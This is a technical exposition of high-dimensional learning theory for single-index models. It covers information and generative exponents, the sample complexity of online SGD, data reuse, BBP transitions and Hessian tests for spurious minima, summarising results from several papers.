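Theorems that assume strict saddles do not cover the cubic activation z³ − 3z, because its loss has no downward curvature on the equator. Ben Arous and colleagues still prove how many samples online SGD needs to learn it. Their method relies on the two assumptions from the previous section: φ(m) is strictly decreasing from m = 0 to m = 1, and the gradient's sampling error e is limited, with E[(e·v)²] ≤ C and E[|e|^(4+ι)] ≤ C·N^((4+ι)/2) at every point of the sphere for some constants C and ι > 0. It does not require convexity, strict saddles or separated critical points.

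Single-sample gradients are about √N long, so Ben Arous and colleagues write the step size as η/N. This makes values of η comparable across dimensions.

### The information exponent

The information exponent k is the order of the first non-zero derivative of φ at m = 0. It measures how flat the population loss is near that point, where a random start almost surely lies.

With Gaussian inputs, k follows from an expansion of the activation f in Hermite polynomials, which are the orthogonal polynomials of the Gaussian distribution. The first three are h₁ = z, h₂ = (z² − 1)/√2 and h₃ = (z³ − 3z)/√6. The coefficient u_j is the average of f(z)h_j(z) over a standard Gaussian z. The average of h_i(a·x)h_j(a·v) is mʲ if i = j and zero otherwise, so without label noise

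φ(m) = 2 Σ u_j²(1 − mʲ).

The information exponent is therefore the smallest j ≥ 1 for which u_j is not zero. Three examples show the procedure:

- z² = 1 + √2·h₂, so φ(m) = 4(1 − m²) and k = 2.
- z³ = 3h₁ + √6·h₃, so φ(m) = 18(1 − m) + 12(1 − m³) and k = 1.
- z³ − 3z = √6·h₃, so φ(m) = 12(1 − m³) and k = 3.

Subtracting 3z from z³ removes the linear component exactly and raises the exponent from 1 to 3. Ben Arous and colleagues list values for many other problems, and *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) adds an activation with exponent 4:

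| Problem | Information exponent k |
|---|---|
| Linear, sigmoid or ReLU activation | 1 |
| Logistic regression | 1 |
| Two Gaussian clusters of unequal size | 1 |
| Two Gaussian clusters of equal size | 2 |
| Phase retrieval with z² or \|z\| | 2 |
| Finding a single principal component | 2 |
| Activation z²·exp(−z²) | 4 |
| Spiked tensor with p indices | p |

### The search time without noise

If the gradient had no noise, the overlap would grow at the rate

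dm/dt = −(η/N)·φ′(m)·(1 − m²),

where t counts steps. The factor 1 − m² appears because x can move only along the sphere. Near the equator the right-hand side is proportional to (η/N)m^(k−1), and a random start has an overlap of about 1/√N. This leads to three cases:

- For k = 1, the overlap grows at a constant rate, and the search takes about N/η steps.
- For k = 2, the growth rate is proportional to the overlap. The overlap grows exponentially, and the search takes about (N log N)/η steps.
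- For k ≥ 3, growth is extremely slow at first, and the search takes about N^(k/2)/η steps.

Integrating the equation also gives the constants. The table shows the number of steps from an overlap of 1/√N to 0.5, in units of N/η:

| Activation | N = 3000 | N = 3,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| z³ | 0.025 | 0.026 |
| z² | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| z³ − 3z | 1.5 | 48 |

The exponent k alone can be misleading at a given dimension. The activation z³ − 2.9z has k = 1, but its linear coefficient is only 0.1. At N = 3000 it takes about 1.0N/η steps, which is 40 times as many as z³ and only a third fewer than z³ − 3z. Integrating φ′ is a safer way to get a practical estimate than relying on k.

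### What noise adds

The gradient error changes the overlap by a random amount at each step, with a standard deviation of sη/N, where s² is the variance of the error along the signal. The errors of different steps are uncorrelated, so after T steps these changes add up to about sη√T/N. If this total exceeds the initial overlap of 1/√N, it can cancel the small overlap that the drift needs. With T = αN steps, one for each sample, avoiding this requires η to be at most about α^(−1/2), ignoring constants.

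But smaller steps also slow the drift. For k ≥ 3, the search without noise takes N^(k/2)/η steps, so α is about N^((k−2)/2)/η. Setting η = α^(−1/2) gives α = N^(k−2), so the number of samples is of order N^(k−1). For k = 2, the same calculation gives N(log N)² samples.

A noisy step makes x longer, mostly in directions unrelated to the signal, so rescaling x to length 1 also shrinks the overlap by a fraction of order η²/N. The drift outweighs this shrinkage at the start only if η is below about N^(−(k−2)/2). With α = N^(k−2), this condition becomes η ≤ α^(−1/2).

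Ben Arous and colleagues turn these estimates into theorems. The table gives the number of samples per parameter, α, with which online SGD provably succeeds or fails as N grows:

| Exponent | Succeeds if α is much larger than | Fails if α is much smaller than |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| k = 2 | (log N)² | log N |
| k ≥ 3 | N^(k−2)·(log N)² | N^(k−2) |

Here, training succeeds if the overlap tends to 1 from a random starting point with positive overlap, and fails if the overlap stays close to zero throughout the run. The success result requires η to be much larger than 1/α and much smaller than 1/√α. The failure result covers any bounded η for k = 1 and 2, and η up to order 1/√α for k ≥ 3.

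For k = 3, training thus needs about N² samples, but the paper also gives a requirement of order N^(3/2), up to a logarithm, just to leave the search phase. The lower figure assumes a fixed η. The drift alone then needs about N^(3/2) steps, so no bounded η can succeed with far fewer. N^(3/2) is only a lower bound on the number of samples, because with a fixed η the noise would overwhelm the drift. At N = 3000, N^(3/2) is about 160,000 and N² is 9 million.

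### Comparing the estimate with simulations

The same reasoning gives a rough sample count for a particular problem. Suppose the search takes cN/η steps without noise. The largest η for which the accumulated error stays below 1/√N is then 1/(cs²), and the search needs about c²s²N samples. At the equator, s² is a polynomial average over two independent Gaussian variables and can be computed by hand. At N = 3000, the estimates are close to the amounts of data in the simulations by Ben Arous and colleagues, nearly all of which went into the search:

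| | Phase retrieval | Cubic activation |
|---|---|---|
| c | 0.43 | 1.48 |
| s² | 192 | 16,416 |
| η | 0.012 | 0.00004 |
| Estimated samples, c²s²N | 110,000 | 110 million |
| Samples in the simulations | 300,000 | 90 million |

The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or three, because setting the accumulated noise equal to the initial overlap is only a rule of thumb.

The number is so large for the cubic activation because, at a typical start, the random error per step is more than 10,000 times the drift (about 128η/N compared with 0.012η/N). The total drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the total error grows only in proportion to the square root of that number. The total drift therefore equals the total error after about 10,000², or 100 million, steps.

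From an overlap of 0.5, the drift is 3η/N for phase retrieval and 6.75η/N for the cubic activation, so the cubic is no longer at a disadvantage. This fits the simulations from that starting point, in which both converged rapidly. In another simulation, Ben Arous and colleagues trained with the activations z³, z² and z³ − 3z on the same 90 million inputs from a random start. Convergence times differed greatly, although z³ and z³ − 3z differ only by a linear term.

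### How the estimate can go wrong

#### The wrong activation

The formula for φ assumes that the learner knows the activation. If f generates the labels but the learner trains with a different activation g, the population loss becomes

φ(m) = constant − 2 Σ u_j(f)·u_j(g)·mʲ.

Only components that f and g share contribute, and they help only if their coefficients have the same sign. Ben Arous and colleagues work through a case in which the two functions share components of degree 2 and 4:

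| Population loss, up to a constant | Result of online SGD from a random start |
|---|---|
| −m² − m⁴ | Reaches the signal with about N log N samples |
| −m⁴ | Reaches the signal, but needs about N³ samples |
| −m² + m⁴ | Reaches an overlap of 0.71 and stays there |
| +m² | Stays near the equator |

In the third case the algorithm achieves weak recovery but never finds the signal exactly, because the loss has its minimum at m = 1/√2. The mismatch is complete if the labels are z² − 1 and the learner fits a linear function. Then φ is constant, so x wanders over the sphere and the learner never finds the direction.

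#### A start on the wrong side

The theorems assume a positive initial overlap. A negative overlap is harmless for phase retrieval, and it matters little when k = 1, because the drift near the equator points towards the signal on both sides. For the cubic activation, only noise can carry a run with a negative overlap across the equator. Ben Arous and colleagues expect similar sample requirements for such starts, but proving this would require a lower bound on the noise in the signal's direction. Without such noise, a run that starts exactly on the equator can stay there forever.

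#### Inputs that are not Gaussian

The Hermite formula depends on Gaussian inputs. If every coordinate of the input is instead 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the signal lies along one axis, then every label in phase retrieval is 1 and the data contain no information about the signal. But Ben Arous and colleagues prove that linear regression keeps the exponent 1 for any centred inputs with uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1 and enough finite moments.

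*Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) shows that, for inputs with independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1, training from a random start follows the same limiting curve as for Gaussian inputs, though the random fluctuations around the curve can differ. The result holds for a number of steps inversely proportional to the step size. For k ≥ 2, the search takes longer than that and starts from an overlap as small as the fluctuations, so the shared curve does not determine the search time.

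The exponent also applies only when the inputs arrive at random. If the learner can choose inputs based on earlier results, the exponent no longer predicts how well SGD performs, according to *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026).

### Transforming the labels

For the cubic activation, averaging the inputs whose labels exceed 2 is much simpler than online SGD and needs far less data. The function z³ − 3z exceeds 2 only when z exceeds 2, so each of these inputs has a projection greater than 2 on the signal v. About 2.3% of inputs meet this condition, and their mean projection is 2.37. The overlap between their average and v reaches 0.5 once n is about 2.6N. For N = 3000 and noiseless labels, this takes about 7800 samples, compared with tens of millions for online SGD.

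Online SGD on the squared error cannot use this because its average step depends on the labels only through averages of the form E[y·q(a)], where q is a function of the input. Theorists call these averages correlational queries. The simpler method instead replaces y with a non-linear function of y that is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it.

In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) define the generative exponent k* as the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. Equivalently, it is the smallest j ≥ 1 for which the average of h_j(a·v), given the label, is nonzero for some labels. For any polynomial activation, k* is 2 if the polynomial is even and 1 otherwise. The cubic activation therefore has k* = 1, while phase retrieval has k* = 2 because no transformation of the label can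 reveal the sign of the projection.

The two exponents can differ greatly. If the label is the projection a·v multiplied by independent Gaussian noise, its average is zero for every input and k is infinite. But the average of the squared label is (a·v)², so squaring reduces the problem to noisy phase retrieval and k* = 2. For z²·exp(−z²), transforming the label does not lower the exponent, and both exponents are 4. Damian and colleagues also construct smooth activations with any given k*.

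Polynomial-time methods based on statistical queries provably need at least about N^(k*/2) samples. A statistical query is a request for the average of any chosen function of input and label, up to a small error. One polynomial-time algorithm succeeds with about N^(k*/2) samples, or N if that is larger. It transforms the labels, combines them with Hermite polynomials of the inputs into a matrix or vector, extracts a direction from it and refines that direction. An exhaustive search would need only about N samples in every case, but its running time is exponential in N.

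For k* up to 2, theory can also give the precise constant for spectral methods. Krzakala, Mergny and Piccolo (2026), in *Spectral Phase Transitions in Gaussian Multi-Index Models*, study labels that depend on several hidden directions. They transform the labels, build a matrix from them and the inputs, and prove that its leading eigenvector has a positive overlap with the hidden directions once α exceeds a certain constant. With the best transformation, this constant equals the threshold for approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm that theorists use as a benchmark. The spectral method reaches this threshold without prior information about the signal.

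### Using each sample twice

SGD can also transform labels without anyone designing it to do so, if it takes two steps on the same sample. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, illustrate this with a single neuron that has activation σ and starts with zero weights. Considering only the part of the gradient that involves the label, a first step of size η/N on the sample (a, y) gives the weights

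w = (η/N)·σ′(0)·y·a.

Since |a|² is about N, the neuron's projection on this same input is now a·w ≈ ησ′(0)y. A second step on the sample then adds

(η/N)·y·σ′(ησ′(0)y)·a,

which contains a non-linear function of the label. With a fresh input a′ this would not happen, because a·a′ is only about √N and the projection would be close to zero. For the cubic activation, a term proportional to y³ is sufficient, since the average of y³ times the projection on v is 324, whereas the average of y times this projection is zero.

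*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) describes "hidden progress", in which the first step makes the neuron's outputs on the training inputs depend on their labels, even though the neuron's overlap with the signal has not improved. Dandi and colleagues tested a single ReLU neuron with N = 5000 and 15,000 samples per step, averaging over 32 runs. On labels from z³ − 3z, two steps on the same batch produced a clear overlap, while steps on fresh batches produced none. Both methods failed on labels from the fourth Hermite polynomial, which is even. The paper also proves that for even activations, no fixed number of steps on a batch of size proportional to N is enough.

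More steps overcome this limitation. In *Repetita Iuvant*, Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024) process one sample at a time, taking two gradient steps on each before discarding it. They prove weak recovery for every polynomial activation with at most about N(log N)² samples. Lee and colleagues obtain a similar rate for a two-layer network trained in stages, and prove that it also reaches a small test error. In their experiment with 1024 ReLU neurons and labels from the third Hermite polynomial, repeated steps on one data set reached a low test error with a number of samples roughly proportional to N, while online SGD did not achieve even weak recovery with far more data.

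Reusing data is not enough if the steps are too small. In the formula for the second step, σ′ is nearly constant when η is small, so the label again enters almost linearly. In *From Information to Generative Exponent*, Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025) prove that the number of samples a two-step method needs is governed by k* when the first step is large, but by k, as in online SGD, when it is small. They also note that the best known guarantees for gradient flow on the full data set, the limit of infinitely small steps, still depend on k.

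Labels can also be transformed without reusing samples. Tsiolis and colleagues describe a method that draws a new sample in each round and updates the neuron's outgoing weight, then its incoming weights. The new outgoing weight depends on y, so the second update contains a term proportional to y². If the first update is large enough, the method needs a nearly linear amount of data whenever the square of the activation has information exponent 1 or 2. For the cubic activation, this exponent is 2.

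### Which lower bounds survive

The table gives the sample requirement as a power of N, ignoring logarithms. In the general formulas, the power is never below 1.

| Method | General formula | z² (k = 2, k* = 2) | z³ − 3z (k = 3, k* = 1) | z²·exp(−z²) (k = 4, k* = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online SGD | k − 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Best method with correlational queries | k/2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| SGD with two steps per sample, large first step | k* − 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
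| Best method with statistical queries | k*/2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Exhaustive search | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A variant of online SGD attains the rate k/2 by descending a smoothed loss, which averages the loss over points around x. Some researchers had conjectured that SGD on the squared error could not beat this rate even when it reuses data. Results by Dandi et al. and Lee et al. disprove this conjecture.

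The power k − 1 still holds for ordinary online SGD. The proof by Ben Arous and colleagues covers training on the sphere with small steps, and most other lower bounds assume that a query can return an answer with the worst possible error. SGD's errors are random, which can make a great difference. For example, no efficient method based on statistical queries can learn parities (whether the sum of certain input bits is odd or even), but SGD on a specially constructed network can. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) therefore analyses standard SGD with its own noise and without confining the weights to a sphere. It proves that SGD needs about N^(k−1) samples, or N if that is larger, for a broad class of predictors that includes some deep networks, provided that rare extreme values do not dominate the gradients and each step uses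 a new sample.

The lower bound of N^(k*/2) is the strongest evidence, though not proof, that some single-index problems are hard for every efficient algorithm. It covers statistical queries and, under a widely used conjecture, algorithms that low-degree polynomials can approximate. Without label noise, some algorithms beat the bound. Damian and colleagues cite ones that exploit periodic activations using lattice reduction, a technique from number theory. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) notes that rigorous results are still scarce for problems with several hidden directions.

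### Flatness or roughness

For online SGD, a flat population loss is enough to explain the delay in the search phase. This explanation does not require the common picture of an algorithm wandering through a rugged landscape and delayed by one critical point after another, even though the exponentially many critical points near the equator seem to support that picture.

Online SGD takes each step on a new sample, so it never descends a fixed empirical landscape. Even if x lies at a spurious minimum of the loss over all n samples, the gradient on the next sample is generally not zero, and its average is the slope of the population loss. For the cubic activation, the population loss has no critical points on the sphere except the equator, v and −v. The estimate c²s²N uses only the slope of φ and the variance of the gradient error, and it is within a factor of three of the amount of data used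 in the simulations. The theorems also give upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors, and their proofs don't count critical points.

Barzilai and Shamir also attribute the delay to flatness. When the gradient's noise is much larger than its average, the weight vector moves almost like a random walk with no preferred direction. Each step adds a multiple of a random input, and a sum of many such vectors has an overlap of only about 1/√N with any given direction. The overlap therefore stays small even when the weights move far, as it would on a perfectly flat loss.

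In the spiked tensor model, both explanations predict the same threshold. Averaging αN noisy tensors is equivalent to observing one tensor with a signal strength λ of order √α. So the requirement α = N^(p−2) for online SGD corresponds to λ = N^((p−2)/2), the strength at which a random start falls outside the band of uninformative minima. The thresholds agree because noise creates minima where the signal's slope and curvature are too weak to remove them, and a weak slope also slows online SGD. A correlation between many critical points and slow training is therefore not evidence that the critical points cause the delay.

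*Learning Single-Index Models with Shallow Neural Networks*, by Bietti, Bruna and colleagues, analyzes a case with a flat loss but no bad minima. The network learns the direction and the activation together, using ReLU neurons that share one direction and have fixed random biases. With enough samples, the empirical landscape is benign, so gradient flow recovers the signal despite non-strict saddles. For k ≥ 3, the guarantee requires about N^k samples. This is only an upper bound, so it does not prove that flatness makes so much data necessary, but the analysis still depends on k even though the landscape is benign.

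Data reuse is harder to reconcile with the idea that training wanders. When Dandi and colleagues trained on the same 15,000 samples twice, the empirical loss was fixed, and with only three samples per parameter, its sampling error was large. If ruggedness were the main obstacle, reusing the samples should have worked less well than drawing fresh ones, but only reuse worked. However, they took large steps, which can pass over small features of the landscape. Gradient descent with small steps on a fixed data set lacks this advantage and can converge to a spurious minimum of the empirical loss.

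## Finding out whether the minima trap gradient descent

Whether gradient descent on a fixed data set stops at a spurious minimum depends on which minima lie in its path, and counting the minima does not determine this. In several models, gradient descent from a random start finds the signal even though the formulas predict exponentially many spurious minima.

### A model with minima that gradient descent avoids

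The clearest example is a variant of the spiked tensor model with a second source of information. In *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?*, Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2019) give the learner a noisy tensor with p indices and a noisy matrix, both built from the same hidden unit vector v. With noise variances Δₚ for the tensor and Δ₂ for the matrix, the loss on the unit sphere is

L(x) = −mᵖ/(pΔₚ) − m²/(2Δ₂) + Gaussian noise,

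where m is the overlap with v. The tensor makes the landscape rugged. The matrix adds a term with the shape of phase retrieval, which curves downward towards the signal at the equator. The number 1/Δ₂ measures the strength of this second term.

For p = 3 and Δₚ = 1, the behaviour changes at three values of 1/Δ₂:

| 1/Δ₂ | What happens above this value |
|---|---|
| 1 | Approximate message passing, the best known algorithm here, finds the signal |
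| 2 | Gradient flow finds it from a random start |
| about 2.5 | The spurious minima on the equator are gone |

When 1/Δ₂ is between 2 and 2.5, gradient flow succeeds despite exponentially many spurious minima. However, the formula for the minima gives a small growth rate, about 0.001 at 1/Δ₂ = 2, which means roughly 19,000 minima at N = 10,000 but only two or three at N = 1000.

To see how gradient flow avoids these minima, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues solved equations that describe it exactly in the limit of large N. The equations track the overlap between the parameters at two different times, the parameters' response to an earlier small change in the loss, and their overlap with the signal. When 1/Δ₂ is 1.5 or 1.9, the loss levels off at the value of the highest spurious minima and stays there. When 1/Δ₂ is 2.3 or 2.7, the loss levels off near the corresponding value but later falls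 to the global minimum.

Gradient flow thus approaches the highest minima whether or not it eventually succeeds. In this model they are also the most numerous minima and the flattest, since the lower edge of their Hessian's spectrum touches zero. Many lower minima still exist when gradient flow starts to succeed, but in the limit of large N, a random starting point has zero probability of lying in their basins of attraction. Predicting when gradient flow succeeds therefore requires knowing when the highest minima stop being minima.

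### The BBP transition

The answer comes from random matrix theory. Let W be a symmetric N × N matrix of independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/N, so that for large N its eigenvalues fill the interval from −2 to 2. Subtracting θvvᵀ lowers the curvature along the unit vector v by θ. How large must θ be before an eigenvector of

M = W − θvvᵀ

points towards v?

Suppose M has an eigenvector u with an eigenvalue λ below −2. Rearranging Mu = λu gives

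u = θ(v·u)(W − λI)⁻¹v.

Taking the inner product with v and dividing by v·u leaves

1 = θ · vᵀ(W − λI)⁻¹v.

For large N, the factor after θ is the average of 1/(w − λ) over the eigenvalues w of W, which equals (|λ| − √(λ² − 4))/2. It reaches its largest value, 1, at the edge λ = −2 and shrinks as λ moves further down. The equation therefore has no solution for θ below 1. For θ above 1, the solution is

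λ = −(θ + 1/θ),

and the squared overlap between u and v is 1 − 1/θ².

| θ | Lowest eigenvalue of M | Overlap of its eigenvector with v |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 1.1 | −2.009 | 0.42 |
| 1.5 | −2.17 | 0.75 |
| 2 | −2.5 | 0.87 |

This change at θ = 1 is the BBP transition, named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. The eigenvector appears at a smaller θ than the curvature along v alone would suggest. At θ = 1.1, the curvature along v is only about −1.1, well inside the interval from −2 to 2. This happens because the lowest eigenvector combines v with directions in which the noise already curves downward.

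At a minimum on the equator of the matrix-tensor model, the Hessian has the same form apart from a positive factor and a shift t:

W + tI − θvvᵀ, with θ = (1/Δ₂) / √((p − 1)/Δₚ + 1/Δ₂).

The shift is larger at minima with lower loss. At the highest minima t = 2, so the bulk of the spectrum starts at zero, and an eigenvalue that leaves the bulk is immediately negative. These minima become saddles at θ = 1, which for p = 3 and Δₚ = 1 means 1/Δ₂ = 2. At lower minima the eigenvalue is still positive when it leaves the bulk, and it turns negative only once θ + 1/θ exceeds t. For t = 2.1, this requires θ above 1.37.

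The equations for gradient flow also give this threshold. If we start the parameters with a tiny overlap with the signal and run the descent for a long time, the overlap grows exactly when θ > 1. Both derivations use methods from theoretical physics, so the threshold remains a mathematical conjecture. Without the matrix, θ is zero for every p ≥ 3, so this instability never appears. This agrees with the earlier finding that the band of minima around the equator persists at any fixed strength of a cubic signal.

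### Testing the point where training stalls

The same calculation suggests a test for other losses:

1. Train until the loss stops falling.
2. Compute the lowest few eigenvalues of the Hessian and their eigenvectors. On a sphere, include the shift that comes from its curvature.
3. Check whether an eigenvalue lies below zero and apart from the rest, and whether its eigenvector has an overlap with the signal well above 1/√N.

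If an eigenvector has a negative eigenvalue and overlaps with the signal, the point is a saddle, and further training should find the signal. If no eigenvalue is negative, the minimum is a trap. If an eigenvalue is negative but its eigenvector does not overlap with the signal, we know only that the loss can still fall. In a simulation, we know the signal and can compute the overlap directly. With real data, we can move a short way along the eigenvector in either direction, resume training, and see whether the error on held-out data drops.

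The Hessian of a loss built from data weights each sample by the second derivative ℓ″. If these weights were unrelated to the input's projection s on the signal, the signal would be a direction like any other. An informative eigenvalue leaves the bulk when samples with a large s² have sufficiently low weights. The normalised phase retrieval loss, with the 0.01 in its denominator replaced by a general constant c, has this property even at a random start. Its weight is (12z² − 4s²)/(c + s²), which is close to −4 when s² is very large and positive when s² is small.

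### Phase retrieval loses its early advantage

Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2024), in *From Zero to Hero*, followed this eigenvalue during training on the normalised loss with c = 1. In the limit of large N, they found three ranges of the sample ratio α:

| Sample ratio | Hessian at a random start | Hessian where training stalls |
|---|---|---|
| α below 1.13 | Uninformative | Uninformative |
| α from 1.13 to 6.55 | Negative curvature towards the signal | Uninformative |
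| α above 6.55 | Negative curvature towards the signal | Negative curvature towards the signal |

In the middle range, gradient descent starts where the curvature would lead it towards the signal, then moves to where the curvature no longer does. As the parameters adapt to the training labels, the eigenvector rotates away from the signal and the eigenvalue returns to the bulk. At α ≈ 5.05, this happens after 3 units of training time.

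In the limit of large N, gradient descent starts with too little overlap to use the early curvature. The overlap after time T is about exp(gT)/√N, where the growth rate g depends on the curvature, so reaching a fixed positive value takes a time of about (log N)/(2g). The negative curvature disappears after a time that doesn't depend on N, so for large enough N it disappears before the overlap reaches that value.

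At practical dimensions the order is often reversed, because log N grows slowly, from 6.9 at a thousand dimensions to 13.8 at a million. In simulations with N between 512 and 2048, runs from random starts recovered the signal at values of α well below 6.55. In one run with N = 2048 and α = 3.1, the loss fell to a plateau where the overlap already had a magnitude of about 0.4. The Hessian there still had a downward direction towards the signal, and the run eventually reached the signal, even though minima at the equator would still have been stable at this α.

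A successful run in moderate dimension is therefore weak evidence about larger dimensions. To remove the early advantage, Bonnaire and colleagues held the overlap at zero for the first 60,000 steps and then released the parameters. Runs now began to succeed at α ≈ 5.5, and the curves for different dimensions nearly coincided. The remaining difference from 6.55 may also be due to finite N. This procedure requires knowing the signal, so it can only be used in simulations.

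The early curvature can also supply a starting point. When gradient descent started at the lowest eigenvector of the Hessian at a random point, it recovered the signal from α ≈ 2.14 onwards. Between 1.13 and 2.14, it reached only a partial overlap with the signal, which suggests that minima away from the equator trapped it.

### Which minima do the trapping

In the matrix-tensor model, the highest minima are also the most numerous. In phase retrieval, the most numerous minima lie inside the band of loss values, so we have to examine the top, middle and bottom of the band separately. Maillard and colleagues did this for c = 0.01 by combining their count with the BBP calculation. The count gives the joint law of predictions and labels at a minimum with a given loss, which determines whether the Hessian has an informative eigenvalue.

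| Sample ratio α | What happens on the equator |
|---|---|
| 2.76 | The highest minima become unstable towards the signal |
| 4.39 | The lowest minima become unstable as well |
| 7.49 | The bound on the number of minima falls below one |

The typical minima, those at the most common loss, become unstable between the first two values.

The interval from 4.39 to 7.49 is long because the count cannot detect a single negative eigenvalue, so it still includes points that have already become saddles. Gradient descent has no true minima of this kind to avoid there. Below 4.39, the typical minima may already be unstable while lower ones are still stable, as in the matrix-tensor model, where the count of minima does account for the separate eigenvalue.

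In their experiments, Maillard and colleagues used N = 512 and between 1000 and 2400 runs per setting, each with new data and a new starting point. They again held the overlap fixed for 60,000 steps, then ran ordinary gradient descent for up to 108,000 steps. They counted a run as a success if the absolute value of the overlap exceeded 0.99. For runs started at the equator, the success rate crossed one half near the threshold predicted for typical minima. An earlier analysis of the same loss by Bonnaire and colleagues had put the transition at about 4.0.

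The failed runs ended with losses inside the predicted band and close to the typical value. At α = 3.5 and 4.5, the Hessian's eigenvalues and the joint distribution of predictions and labels also matched the calculation for typical minima. The match at α = 4.5 indicates that the transition is not sharp at N = 512, since even the lowest minima should be unstable at that α.

This agreement supports the assumption that typical minima trap gradient descent, but nobody has calculated the basins of attraction. If all basins were equally large, the most numerous minima would trap most runs. But a rare kind of minimum with unusually large basins could trap more runs, and counting minima would not reveal this.

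The predictions are less accurate in two other cases. For c = 1, the calculated threshold for typical minima is 5.94, but the transition in simulations at N = 512 lay between 4.15 and 5.20. The other estimates for this loss are 5.55 from a more careful extrapolation in N, 6.55 from sampling the points where training stalls, and 6.9 from the replica method. These differences are a reasonable guide to how accurate such thresholds currently are.

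In the second case, gradient descent starts with positive overlap. It then needs less data to succeed, but the observed boundary lies at a clearly lower α than the predicted one. Many failed runs ended at minima with a higher overlap than they started with, so the minima at the starting overlap were not the ones that trapped them. Correcting for this reduced the discrepancy but did not remove it. Maillard and colleagues attribute the rest to finite N and to their use of average instead of typical counts.

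### A neuron that needs twelve times the data

The results so far assume that the learner knows the activation. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) study two-layer networks without this assumption. They train only the first-layer weights, use all the data at every step, and let the size of the data set grow in proportion to the dimension.

Their simplest example is a single neuron that learns from phase retrieval labels, s². Its activation is GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, so the neuron cannot represent the labels exactly, but its weight vector can still align with the signal. The loss is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. In simulations with N from 1000 to 4000 and 60 runs per setting, the chance of reaching an overlap of 0.5 rose sharply near the predicted α = 6.0.

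The best known efficient method, a spectral method with the best transformation of the labels, needs only α = 0.5 to achieve weak recovery, one-twelfth as much. Krzakala and colleagues point out that the matrices in spectral methods are Hessians of quadratic losses in which the labels determine the weight of each sample. In effect, gradient descent also runs a spectral method. Its first steps fit the neuron to the training labels, and the fitted neuron then determines the weights in the Hessian. These weights are generally not the best ones, which explains why gradient descent needs a larger α.

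The choice of starting point and activation makes a large difference. Starting from the best spectral estimate instead of a random vector reduced the required data about fivefold. With the activation 9(1 − exp(−z²/9)), which is close to z² near zero, the threshold from a random start fell from 6.0 to 3.6. The threshold also moves during training, as it does in the work of Bonnaire and colleagues:

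| Activation | At the start | After 10 steps | Extrapolated to long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeLU | 4.35 | 5.85 | 6.05 |
| 9(1 − exp(−z²/9)) | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

The extrapolated values apply when N is large. In moderate dimensions, gradient descent may still succeed with less data because the Hessian is more informative at the start of a run.

#### The proved part and the conjectured part

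Montanari and Wang prove their results for any number of steps that stays fixed as N grows. In problems such as phase retrieval, where no transformation of the labels is correlated with the projection on the signal, the overlap with the signal stays near zero during these steps. They also prove a formula for a threshold in α. Above it, the Hessian at the current parameters has a separate negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector points partly towards the signal. Below it, none of the lowest eigenvectors points towards the signal.

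The proof has to handle a dependence between the parameters and the inputs, because the Hessian is computed on the same data used for training. Each training step reveals only a few linear combinations of the inputs. Once we fix these, the rest of the data is still Gaussian and independent of the training path. The dependence therefore adds only a low-rank matrix to the Hessian, which leaves the bulk of the spectrum unchanged but can create eigenvalues outside it.

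The threshold for long training requires a further assumption, that the limiting equations for the dynamics settle down. The proof also stops before the neuron learns anything about the signal, because escaping along the negative direction takes on the order of log N steps, which exceeds any fixed number as N grows. The simulations support the hypothesis that gradient descent does escape this way, and that the Hessian's threshold is therefore also the threshold for learning, but no one has proved it.

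#### Delayed generalisation

If the hypothesis is right, training above the threshold should have two stages, and performance on new data should improve only in the second, a delay called grokking. Montanari and Wang observed it in a single run with the GeLU neuron at N = 5000 and α = 17.5. At first the training loss fell while the test loss stayed near its initial value and the overlap remained small. After about 80 steps the overlap rose quickly, the test loss fell, and both losses settled at around 0.6.

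The delay should be longest just above the threshold, where the negative eigenvalue is closest to zero. Runs with a smaller step size show this pattern:

| α | Behaviour at N = 5000 |
|---|---|
| 5 | The overlap stays near zero throughout |
| 10 | The overlap rises after about 300 steps |
| 15 | The overlap rises after about 100 steps |
| 50 | The overlap rises quickly, and the test loss stays close to the training loss |

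A flat test loss therefore does not prove that a minimum has trapped the run. At step 200, the runs at α = 5 and α = 10 would both have shown a small overlap, but only one was stuck. The Hessian can help tell such cases apart.

### More neurons make the starting point more informative

Extra neurons can also improve the curvature at the starting point. Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota (2025), in *Overparametrization bends the landscape*, extend phase retrieval to networks that average the input's squared projections onto their neurons' weight vectors. The target network has r neurons, the trained network has h, and the loss is again the squared error divided by c plus the label. They calculate how much data it takes for the Hessian at a random starting point to have an eigenvector that points towards the target.

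Adding neurons usually lowers this requirement. If h becomes very large while remaining much smaller than N, the threshold approaches

α = r(c + 1)/2.

For r = 1 and c = 1 this is 1, compared with 1.13 for a single trained neuron. As c approaches zero, it approaches r/2, the lowest value at which weak recovery is possible in this problem. This happens because the average over many random neurons is nearly the same for every input, so a sample's weight in the Hessian depends almost entirely on its label, as in a spectral method, rather than on the random prediction of one neuron.

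Adding neurons can, however, raise the threshold slightly near the width at which the BBP transition changes type. In the spiked-matrix example, the eigenvector's overlap with v grows continuously from zero as θ passes 1, but in wide networks it jumps from zero to a positive value at the threshold.

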